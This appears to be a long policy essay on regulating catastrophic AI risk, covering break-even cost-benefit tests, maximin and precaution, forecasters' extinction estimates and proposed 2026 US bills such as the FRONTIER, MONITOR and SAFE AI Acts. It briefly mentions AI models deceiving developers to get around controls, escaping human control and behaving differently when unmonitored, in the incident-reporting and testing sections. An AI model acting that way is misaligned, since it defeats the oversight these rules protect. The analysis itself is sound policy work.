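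The objection is strongest when the loss has no practical limit. Some philosophers count all the people who might live in the future if humanity survives, which makes extinction so bad that almost any sacrifice to prevent it seems worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley point out that a government reasoning this way might build self-sustaining underground colonies, or cut pensions and medical care to pay for very small reductions in risk. They think voters would not accept this, so they base their own argument on the deaths of people who are alive now or will be within a few years. OMB's 2003 text suggests discounting as usual and discussing the effects on later generations separately, which also falls well short of counting trillions of future people.

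If the loss from a catastrophe is assumed to be finite, a rule to prevent it can fail a cost-benefit test. A rule that cost $3.3 trillion a year, about 12% of American GDP, would have to lower the yearly chance of the catastrophe by at least 1 in 1,000 to pass. If the yearly chance were already below that, the rule would fail even if it eliminated the risk.

Shulman and Thornley would also deny that the probability is tiny. Using published estimates, they put an American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster over ten years at about 1%. That is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident, a risk large enough to justify seat belts. But more than half of that 1% comes from a single author's estimate for AI, and they admit that the AI estimates are the most speculative. They also mention an earlier survey in which AI researchers' answers changed implausibly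 when the questions were reworded slightly.

Broughel's objection therefore doesn't defeat every rule, but a rule should fail if the $3.3 quadrillion loss is the only argument for it. That loss is the same for every proposal, good or bad, so it cannot help an agency choose between them. Supporters should have to describe the steps by which their rule would prevent the catastrophe and test the steps that can be tested. For example, if a rule makes companies block requests for help with biological weapons, researchers can measure how many requests get through before and after.

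### The lives a delay could cost

The cost of an AI rule includes more than paperwork and testing. If AI finds new medicines, a rule that delays it may also cost lives, and an agency has to value them at the same rate as the lives it hopes to protect. The break-even formula becomes:

required reduction in probability = (cost of complying + value of the benefits delayed) / loss if the catastrophe occurs

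Suppose AI-designed treatments would save 12,000 American lives a year, and the $1 billion rule delays them by a month. The delay would lead to 1,000 deaths, valued at $10 billion. The rule's total cost would rise to $11 billion, and to break even it would have to lower the yearly risk by 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 3.3 million. If a year's pause delayed treatments that would have saved 300,000 lives, the loss would be $3 trillion, and the pause would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 1,100.

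In 2024 work that he summarises in the 2025 paper, Jones considered AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time risk of killing everyone. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. Someone who expects to die of cancer in a few years may reasonably accept more danger from AI for a cure. Leigh cites other economists who found that, under some assumptions, people would prefer not to develop transformative AI at all.

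The benefits of future AI systems are as unprecedented as the catastrophe they might cause, so an agency that demands hard evidence of the danger should also demand hard evidence that AI will produce life-saving cures. The prospect of a long and prosperous future gives people more to lose if AI is delayed, but also more to lose if AI kills them. Jones notes that faster growth would raise the value of staying alive to enjoy it.

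The loss from delay depends on what the rule holds up. If a company must test a new model for a month before releasing it, hospitals and laboratories can still use their existing models, so patients lose only what the new model would have added in that month. A ban on training more capable systems could delay much more. Some rules may even increase the gains from AI by preventing accidents, which Jackson expects to reduce those gains.

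### Which way the review leans

Officials can usually estimate the cost of complying with a rule, and companies will be eager to supply figures. Officials may also find forecasts of AI's benefits for medicine and economic growth. If they leave out the risk of an AI catastrophe because nobody can quantify it, they in effect count it as zero, and the review will be biased against rules even if everyone involved is honest.

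Describing the catastrophe in words only partly corrects this. Farber worried that a desire for rigour would leave such dangers "swept to the margins of analysis". The reader of a review sees a net loss of $1 billion in the main table and a few paragraphs about extinction below it. The nuclear regulator's staff also relied on unpriced benefits when they recommended filters for reactors, but the filters never became a requirement.

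An arbitrary number would determine the result, as it did in the ranking for Breyer's group. If the $1 billion rule removes 1% of the risk, its benefit is $33 billion at a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 but $3.3 million at 1 in 10 million. OIRA, whose reviews have tended to weaken rules, might prefer the lower risk estimate, while an agency that wants to regulate could choose the higher one.

An agency could put the break-even figures in the main table, next to the costs. It would state what share of the risk it expects the rule to remove, with any evidence from tests, and how large the risk must be for the rule's benefits to match its costs. The official who signs the rule would then have to say publicly whether a yearly risk of 1 in 33,000 is believable, and why. OMB would not have to rewrite its 2003 circular, which already permits break-even analysis when benefits are hard to quantify.

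## Maximin and precaution against AI catastrophe

An official who must say publicly whether a yearly risk of 1 in 33,000 is believable may honestly answer that nobody knows. Maximin is a rule for deciding anyway, by ignoring probabilities, finding the worst possible outcome of each option, and picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without limits, the rule would forbid almost everything, because somebody can imagine a disaster for nearly any technology. Its defenders therefore reserve it for particular circumstances.

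### When maximin makes sense

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its best-known defence in 1971. He imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor, and argued that they would want the worst position to be as good as possible. He thought the rule plausible when people have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gaining more than the minimum it guarantees, and when the other options could have outcomes they could hardly accept. The argument works best when all three conditions hold fully, and Rawls did not recommend maximin for ordinary decisions.

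In 2006 another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, used these conditions to defend a version of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. But if you knew the chance of being shot was 1 in 10 million, you might take the $100 gamble.

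Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that a purely imaginary disaster cannot rule out an option. He thought climate change met all the conditions, partly because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He said much the same about genetically modified crops, and the philosopher Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Cass Sunstein has pointed out that the crops and the reactors now look like poor examples. A technology can seem to meet the conditions when it is new but no longer seem to after people have lived with it.

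An AI catastrophe clearly meets Rawls's condition about unacceptable outcomes. People dispute whether anyone has reliable probabilities for it. The condition about gains is the hardest to meet, because people hope to gain a great deal from AI.

### Four objections

Sunstein examined maximin as a rule for regulators in a 2024 article, with AI as one of his recurring examples. He considered four objections to it and thought some were much better than others.

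Sunstein considers the weakest objection to be that maximin is trivial. If it cost $1 to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, anyone would pay without needing a theory to justify it. Sunstein accepted that real precautions are rarely so easy. A government that tried to eliminate the worst case for every pandemic might have to keep people at home indefinitely. The interesting question is whether to follow maximin when doing so means giving up a lot, and Rawls's condition about gains leaves that unanswered because it assumes that little would be given up.

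Economists have objected that maximin makes sense only for people with an infinite aversion to risk, who would give up near-certain wealth to escape a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Sunstein replied that this example assumes known odds, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty. But he conceded that the objection can succeed under bounded uncertainty. If analysts know that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, it makes little sense to act as though it were certain.

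Others, including the economist Milton Friedman, denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. On this view, an official who approves an AI system has assigned a probability to its causing harm, even without admitting it. Sunstein answered that his two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers. An observer could infer probabilities from the dogs' behaviour, but those probabilities would not show the actual danger. He asked whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years was 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and saw no basis for an answer.

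Sunstein took most seriously the objection that Knightian uncertainty is rare, since regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities, such as 1% to 5%. He largely agreed, but thought that exceptions do arise and that people are living with some now. If officials could agree that the yearly chance of AI catastrophe was at least 1 in 10,000, a $1 billion rule that removed 1% of the risk would pass a break-even test, so they would not need maximin.

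Instead of a fixed rule, Sunstein proposed asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people would lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option could turn out at +10 or −5, and another at +15 or −6. Maximin favours the first, but that is sensible only if the difference between −5 and −6 matters a lot, for instance because it means life or death. If that difference hardly matters and the extra gain does, the second option is better. Officials can often make this kind of rough comparison without knowing any probabilities.

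Sunstein also warned that a country that spent heavily to remove one potential catastrophe of unknown probability might have nothing left for dangers that were terrible but not catastrophic, including some with a 90% chance of happening. AI would also have to compete for funding with engineered viruses, nuclear war and any other catastrophe people could plausibly describe.

He concluded that decision theory cannot settle the hardest cases. He thought strong protective measures were reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, and he gave AI as one example. He accepted that some of these precautions might prove unnecessary.

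### Sunstein's precautionary principle

This seems a long way from Sunstein's 1999 article with Timur Kuran, which recommended cost-benefit analysis as a check on expensive responses to frightening stories. Even in 2020, Sunstein wrote in *Maximin* that the rule was in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", although the abstract on the journal's page has the milder "not a good idea". He allowed exceptions for Knightian uncertainty and for some other cases in which the worst outcomes are bad enough or likely enough. He also pointed out that a new technology may offer "miracles", very large gains of low or unknown probability, which are the mirror image of catastrophes.

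Sunstein still wants officials to ask what a precaution costs, and in 1999 he and Kuran already worried that governments might neglect serious dangers. But he now asks an agency to show less before it acts. In 1999, he and Kuran wanted judges to ask whether an agency could plausibly show that its rule did more good than harm. An agency that relies on maximin has no probabilities with which to show this, so a judge who applied the 1999 test strictly could strike down a measure that Sunstein called reasonable in 2024.

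Maximin may also be easier to exploit in a scare. Its supporters have to show only that a disaster is realistic, whereas cost-benefit analysis would require them to defend a probability. A vivid story can make a disaster seem realistic, which is how an availability cascade works. If an agency uses maximin, the people who decide which threats are realistic need as much protection from sudden public alarm as Kuran and Sunstein wanted for regulators in general.

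Sunstein had long criticised the precautionary principle, but he developed a version for extreme dangers, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Farber describes several forms of it, each stricter than the last. The mildest only requires regulators to consider catastrophes even when they are highly unlikely. A stricter form adds a margin of safety, much as a homeowner pays more for fire insurance than the average loss from fire. The size of the margin depends on its price. Under the strictest, officials identify the worst case and try to eliminate it.

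Suppose a type of AI accident causes an expected loss of $100 million a year, and a precaution would prevent it entirely. Under the mildest form of the precautionary principle, an agency could justify spending up to $100 million. With a margin of safety, it might spend $150 million. Under the strictest form, the expected loss doesn't set a limit, so the agency might spend $5 billion. Only the strictest form can be applied without estimating the loss and its probability. An agency that says it is following the principle should therefore state which form it means.

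### What caution could cost

Rawls's condition about gains is easier to test now that forecasters have put numbers on AI's possible benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a June and July 2026 survey of a panel that included AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The median expert predicted that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progressed rapidly, and 1.65 million if it progressed slowly. American life expectancy in 2100 would be 95 years with rapid progress and 85 with slow progress. Rich countries' economies would grow by 5% in 2050 with rapid progress, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades.

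If the forecasts are right, these gains are too large for anyone to "care little" about them. But many of the forecasters had doubts, because they expected poverty and weak health systems to keep deaths high whatever treatments AI discovered. Other estimates are more modest. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups expected the American economy to grow 2.5% a year, compared with 2.0% in typical medium-run forecasts.

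The panel also expected average life satisfaction worldwide, which was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, to rise to only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advanced. A defender of precaution could argue that if more wealth would barely change how people rate their lives, giving some of it up would do them little harm. This argument is much stronger for lost income than for deaths from malaria, because people who die young are missing from surveys of life satisfaction.

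The same panel had considered the dangers a few weeks earlier. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. In a world of 8 billion people, the extra 8 percentage points amount to at least 64 million expected deaths. At the 2050 rate, slow progress would mean about 1.1 million more deaths a year from the three diseases, and these would take nearly 60 years to reach 64 million.

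Longer lives could outweigh both figures. Ten more years for each of 330 million Americans is 3.3 billion years of life. If the 64 million people in the other calculation each lost 40 years, the total would be about 2.6 billion. Both the gains and the losses are very large, so Rawls's condition fails for a choice between rapid AI progress and a long halt. These sums can't show whether fast or slow progress is better, because they mix forecasts for different dates and leave out most countries and diseases.

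It comes much closer to holding for a modest rule, such as a month of testing before release, which would delay most of the gains only slightly. Maximin therefore supports safety tests more strongly than it supports a ban on developing more capable systems, even though a ban seems more cautious.

### Release, licensing or a ban

An invented example shows how the rule works and how easily its result can change. A government can either let companies release frontier AI freely or require a licence for each new system. The numbers are each outcome's total value to society.

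| Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Free release | +100 | −1,000 |
| Licensing | +80 | −200 |

Maximin picks licensing because a worst case of −200 is better than one of −1,000. Licensing gives up 20 points in the best case, but the rule would pick it even if it gave up 20,000, because maximin compares only worst cases.

Suppose someone now proposes a ban, which would produce no gains from AI. If officials assume that it would do no harm either, its worst outcome is 0 and maximin picks the ban. But under a ban, a less careful country might build the technology instead, or a pandemic might spread that better AI would have helped to stop. If the ban's worst outcome is −300, maximin picks licensing again. Maximin spares officials from guessing probabilities, but its choice depends heavily on how well they have imagined each option's worst case.

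If every option could end in extinction, their worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin gives no guidance. This problem could easily arise with AI. Supporters of a pause say that continued development might kill everyone, and opponents can describe a path by which a pause does the same. Officials would then have to judge which path is more likely, though maximin was supposed to let them choose without doing so.

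Farber surveys methods that use more of the table. One of them takes a weighted average of the best and worst outcomes. If *a* is the weight on the worst case, the score of an option is:

score = (1 − *a*) × best outcome + *a* × worst outcome

Free release scores 100 − 1,100*a* and licensing scores 80 − 280*a*. The two are equal when 820*a* = 20, so free release scores higher only if *a* is below about 0.024, which means putting more than 97% of the weight on the best case. An official who gave the best and worst cases equal weight would score free release at −450 and licensing at −60.

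That result depends on how much of AI's benefit licensing gives up. If the possible gains were much larger, with a best outcome of +1,000 under free release and +500 under licensing, free release would score higher whenever *a* was below about 0.38. A moderately hopeful official might then choose it. Licensing would still be the maximin choice, because the worst outcomes have not changed.

Farber likes this method because the arithmetic is simple and the value judgement is visible. Officials have to state the best and worst cases they consider plausible and how pessimistic they want to be, and legislators and journalists can then challenge each answer. But when there are only two outcomes, the formula is identical to expected value, with *a* in place of the probability of disaster. An official could describe 0.024 as an attitude rather than a prediction, but people who disagree about the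 danger would probably disagree about *a* too.

Farber also describes robust decision making, a method developed at RAND. Analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures, rather than for the best option. They run a computer model with hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find the conditions in which a policy fails, redesign the policy and run the model again.

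For the licensing scheme, analysts might count any loss greater than 150 as a failure. Suppose the scheme fails in 120 of 1,000 futures, and in 100 of those somebody stole a model before its safety tests were complete. Officials then know which weakness to fix first, although nobody has had to estimate how likely theft is. The analysts add a security requirement, which lowers the best outcome from +80 to +75 but reduces the failures to 25. Most of the remaining failures involve systems built abroad, so the next step might be an agreement with other governments.

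Robust decision making relies on a computer model that turns assumptions into outcomes. Analysts can build a reasonably good model of a flood or a water shortage, but for an AI system that escapes human control, they would have to invent many of the rules. A policy that worked in 1,000 simulated futures might still fail in reality. The number of simulated failures also doesn't give the probability of failure, because the analysts choose which futures to include. The method is therefore more useful for improving a licensing scheme than for deciding whether the danger justifies one.

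### Fat tails

Climate economists have debated whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis can handle catastrophes. In 2009 Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, argued that it may break down when a danger has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they get worse. Scientists have limited evidence about how strongly the climate will respond to carbon dioxide, so they cannot confidently rule out extreme warming. If the damage grows faster than the probability shrinks, the worst outcomes can dominate the calculation.

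Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of losing $1 trillion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $10 trillion, a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each step adds $10 billion to the expected loss, so the total rises without limit. If the tail were thinner, with the probability falling by a factor of 100 at each step instead of 10, the steps would add $10 billion, $1 billion, $100 million and so on. The total would never exceed about $11.1 billion, and leaving out the most extreme outcomes would cause only a small error.

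Weitzman's own version concerned people's welfare and used a standard assumption that the value of an extra dollar rises without limit as people become poorer. Combined with a fat tail, this assumption implies that society should pay almost anything to avoid even a small chance of ruin. Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending, but concluded that the answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail, and that leaving out the tail hides this choice.

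William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economic modelling of climate change, made the main reply. He argued that the result holds only under special assumptions, above all that the loss of welfare has no limit. If the loss has a limit, the sum is finite. In the example above, stopping at a loss of $1 quadrillion leaves four steps and an expected loss of $40 billion. If there were no limit, the same argument would require almost unlimited spending against asteroids and every other danger with a tiny chance of ending civilisation. Governments can also correct their policies as they learn more about the climate.

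Nordhaus thought the tail mattered. In a passage Farber quotes, Nordhaus compared carbon emissions to spinning a roulette wheel and recommended paying an insurance premium to avoid it. He admitted that the difficulty is working out how large the premium should be.

Weitzman's argument applies only partly to AI. Climate scientists can estimate the shape of the tail from measurements and physical models, and nobody has comparable evidence for AI. Extinction also limits the number of deaths, at least if an agency counts only people alive today. But his general warning still applies. When evidence is scarce, an analyst should widen the range of outcomes, and a single best estimate will leave out the part that matters most.

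### How far the forecasts differ

Officials would need maximin less if they could trust the probabilities that experts already give. From June to October 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists, to estimate long-term dangers and try to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that a quarter of the AI experts gave at least 12%, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number close to zero.

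Later surveys asked about different events, so their numbers are not directly comparable. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In the table, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and a "smaller disaster" means at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

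| Who answered | Event caused by AI | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is slow | Catastrophe by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | Catastrophe by 2100 | 10% |
| Experts, 2026 | Smaller disaster by 2050 | 62% |
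| Superforecasters, 2026 | Smaller disaster by 2050 | 70% |

The experts' median estimate for extinction was about eight times the superforecasters', but the superforecasters were slightly more worried about the smaller disaster. The two groups therefore seem to agree that AI will probably cause serious accidents, but to disagree about whether it could do something far worse.

Discussion does not reliably close the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Past accuracy does not show whom to believe either. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the specialists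 did about equally well on 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had been settled by mid-2025.

The answers also depend on who is asked. People who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard answered a similar question before it began, and their median was in the 40–60% range, about ten times that of the AI researchers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 models from 33 developers to the researchers' question. These answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from human writing, which includes years of argument about these numbers.

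This gap could change the decision in the licensing example. A government using expected value would choose free release at the superforecasters' 0.38% and licensing at the experts' 3%, because the two options have equal expected value at about 2.4%.

### Should policy use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases, as a car insurer does, or from a theory of how something works, as astronomers do for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so their estimates are guesses. They add that a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

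A good record on other questions would not show that these guesses are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a common scoring system, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. We therefore cannot tell from existing scores whether people who are good at predicting elections exaggerate the risk of very rare disasters.

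They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. That is plausible, but they leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, on the grounds that the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in this claim either.

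The law professor Matthew Tokson replied a few weeks later in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024). He argued that governments have often acted on dangers they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He recommended maximin for AI because many experts consider the danger substantial. He saw SB 1047, California's proposed safety bill for frontier models, as a small step in the right direction. He accepted that a rule might still be unjustified if AI's uncertain benefits outweighed its uncertain harms.

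Tokson also thinks that forecasters have more evidence than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. Forecasters can split the catastrophe into steps, look for precedents for each, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The precedents include AI beating people at chess and many other tasks, existing systems sometimes pursuing goals that their makers did not intend, and more capable species driving others extinct.

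The precedents make the story more credible, but they do not narrow the estimate much. If each of three steps has a probability between 10% and 90%, their product could be anywhere from 0.1% to 73%. Tokson also says that most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. That matches the answers to one wording of the question in the 2023 survey, but on the wording in the table, half of the researchers answered 5% or less.

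But Tokson's recommendation does not depend on the 10% figure. Maximin requires only that the threat be realistic, as Gardiner put it, and that avoiding it not require too much sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor compare extinction forecasts to a prediction that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would act on without evidence. Unlike the aliens, AI systems are known to exist, companies are making them more capable, and researchers can observe some of the failures that worry people. This seems enough to justify precautions that require little sacrifice. It is much weaker support for a ban, because the more people have to give up, the more evidence they can reasonably demand. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would help even if the risk proved negligible.

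In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) argued instead that rules made in advance cannot prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and preferred insurance and compensation afterwards. This approach could work well for a faulty medical system or a crashed network, but it offers nothing against extinction because nobody would be left to pay or be compensated.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes a position between the two camps. He proposes that officials keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. He gives the example of a die with three hidden faces and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6. The three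 hidden faces could all have stars too, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. Someone who guesses from the visible faces would say 1/3.

An expert who gives a 25% chance of extinction might have strong evidence that the chance is one in four, or might know almost nothing and be judging from a little evidence, a quarter of which points towards catastrophe. In the first case, 75% of the evidence counts against a catastrophe. In the second, the evidence rules out almost nothing, so a catastrophe is more than 99% plausible. The difference matters to someone considering maximin, because the rule is meant for people who know very little.

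Lohn admits that these measures are also attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that different ways of combining experts' answers can give strange results. Someone who knows nothing about a danger can also rate it highly plausible, because they cannot rule it out. An agency that acted on plausibility alone would therefore react most strongly to the dangers it had studied least. The extra questions are more useful for guiding research. If experts differ mainly over how much evidence there is against a catastrophe, an agency could fund tests that might provide such evidence, such as tests of whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it.

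## Proposals for an AI regulator

Running such tests requires access to the companies' models, and making a company act on the results requires legal authority. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a comparison in the newsletter Transformer (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the US Congress had three serious proposals by December 2026 for a regulator that could do both: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law, but each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange for tests of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

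### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the earliest of these bills, H.R. 9925. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill predates Jacob Coxon's post by several weeks.

The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. Their duties grow with their size:

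| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Any | Any | Report serious incidents, and publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether the safeguards are good enough |

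A company reaches a higher tier only if it meets both the revenue and spending thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would escape both kinds of audit. The regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so it could not respond if companies learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Developers would have 72 hours to report a serious incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the sponsors' June draft allowed 15 days, and that three of the four kinds of incident involve no actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The reports would start a record of small failures, which AI lacks.

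The strongest power in the July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping with weapons, by committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without human oversight, or by evading human control.

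The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. It would last at most 45 days, and judges could hear only constitutional challenges until the Secretary issued a final order. The company would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to rule. If both took all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order, with written reasons, before the provisional order expired. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

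Kuran and Sunstein wanted review before action, but this procedure lets the government act first, which is sensible for a danger that could spread within hours. The procedure then limits how long the government can act on fear alone. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

The bill would create an Under Secretary for AI Security to write the rules and license the organisations that judge the largest companies. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official without a Senate vote, and the bill sets no qualifications, fixed term or protection from dismissal. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary before halting a model but could ignore the advice, even if only the Under Secretary was an expert.

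*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, makes a fair complaint in its title. The bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions and authorises no money for it. The companies' fees would cover only a register of large developers. The sponsors' June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to vote for the money, but the office would at least have had an authorised amount to request.

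### Do the benefits outweigh the risk?

The July bill includes a form of cost-benefit test. A very large developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Kuran and Sunstein wanted judges to apply a similar test to rules, but the bill requires the licensed organisation to apply this one.

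Suppose, with invented figures, that a model brings benefits worth $30 billion a year and could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The model passes if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is below about 1 in 333. An auditor who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 calculates an expected loss of $10 billion and approves the safeguards, while one who puts it at 1 in 100 calculates $100 billion and rejects them. If the catastrophe would kill every American, a loss of $3.3 quadrillion at the values used earlier, the threshold falls to 1 in 110,000. This bill would let a private organisation selected by the company choose the disputed probability, whereas Breyer's group would at least have chosen it within government.

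The test is also weaker than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis because it compares a model's total benefits with its total expected harm, so it allows more danger from more useful models. At a 1 in 1,000 chance, the model in the example passes with $10 billion a year of expected harm. A safeguard that cost $1 billion a year and halved that harm would be worth having, since it would prevent $5 billion a year in losses, but the model passes without it.

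The Under Secretary could fix much of this without a new law, because each organisation must submit its methods to get a licence and the regulator sets minimum requirements for assessments. The regulator could require all of them to report results at the same range of probabilities, give the probability at which each model would fail, and say which further safeguards would be worth their cost.

### Licences, standards and inspectors

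Trahan later revised the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three proposals because it has no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July bill, it leaves stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing. Independent organisations would do the testing, as under FRONTIER.

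When there isn't enough evidence to tell whether a model is dangerous, the July FRONTIER Act lets the company go ahead unless the Secretary can justify an emergency order, whereas a licensing law makes it wait until the government agrees. This difference could matter more than any other detail of the bills when the danger is unprecedented, because evidence may stay scarce for years. Licensing guards better against missing a catastrophic danger, but it also lets an anxious official delay a harmless model by not deciding.

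The SAFE AI Act comes from Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

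The draft would also let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or the resources they put into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Of the proposals, this one deals most directly with a loss of control, but it is also the hardest to test by experience because nobody has measured how the danger changes when capabilities grow more slowly.

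| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Licensed organisations assess the largest developers | Company publishes a report on the model | Bars new state duties on auditing, transparency and incident reports |
| FRONTIER, revised | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standard | Leaves stronger laws in place |
| MONITOR | Independent organisations | Government approval | Leaves stronger laws in place |
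| SAFE, draft | Government evaluators inside companies | Model meets federal standards | Leaves stronger laws in place |

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a framework on "catastrophic" AI risks on October 7. The same day, a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Cantwell's framework is not a bill and creates no powers that a court could enforce.

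### One hazard at a time

Each of these proposals would regulate a single technology. None would create a priority-setting body, because nobody in the new office would compare AI with radon, pandemics or road accidents. This risks what Breyer called tunnel vision. Officials whose whole job is to prevent an AI catastrophe have little reason to notice that their last $100 million would save more lives elsewhere, and Congress would judge them by AI accidents alone.

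A single-hazard office may also choose the wrong tool for its own hazard. If screening DNA orders were a cheaper defence against a biological attack than restricting models, the Under Secretary in the July bill could not order the screening or move money to it. The bill also makes the emergency order the only way any federal official, including the president, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Health officials who feared an attack would have to persuade the Commerce Secretary. Companies would have a single procedure to follow, but a department that promotes American business would decide the case.

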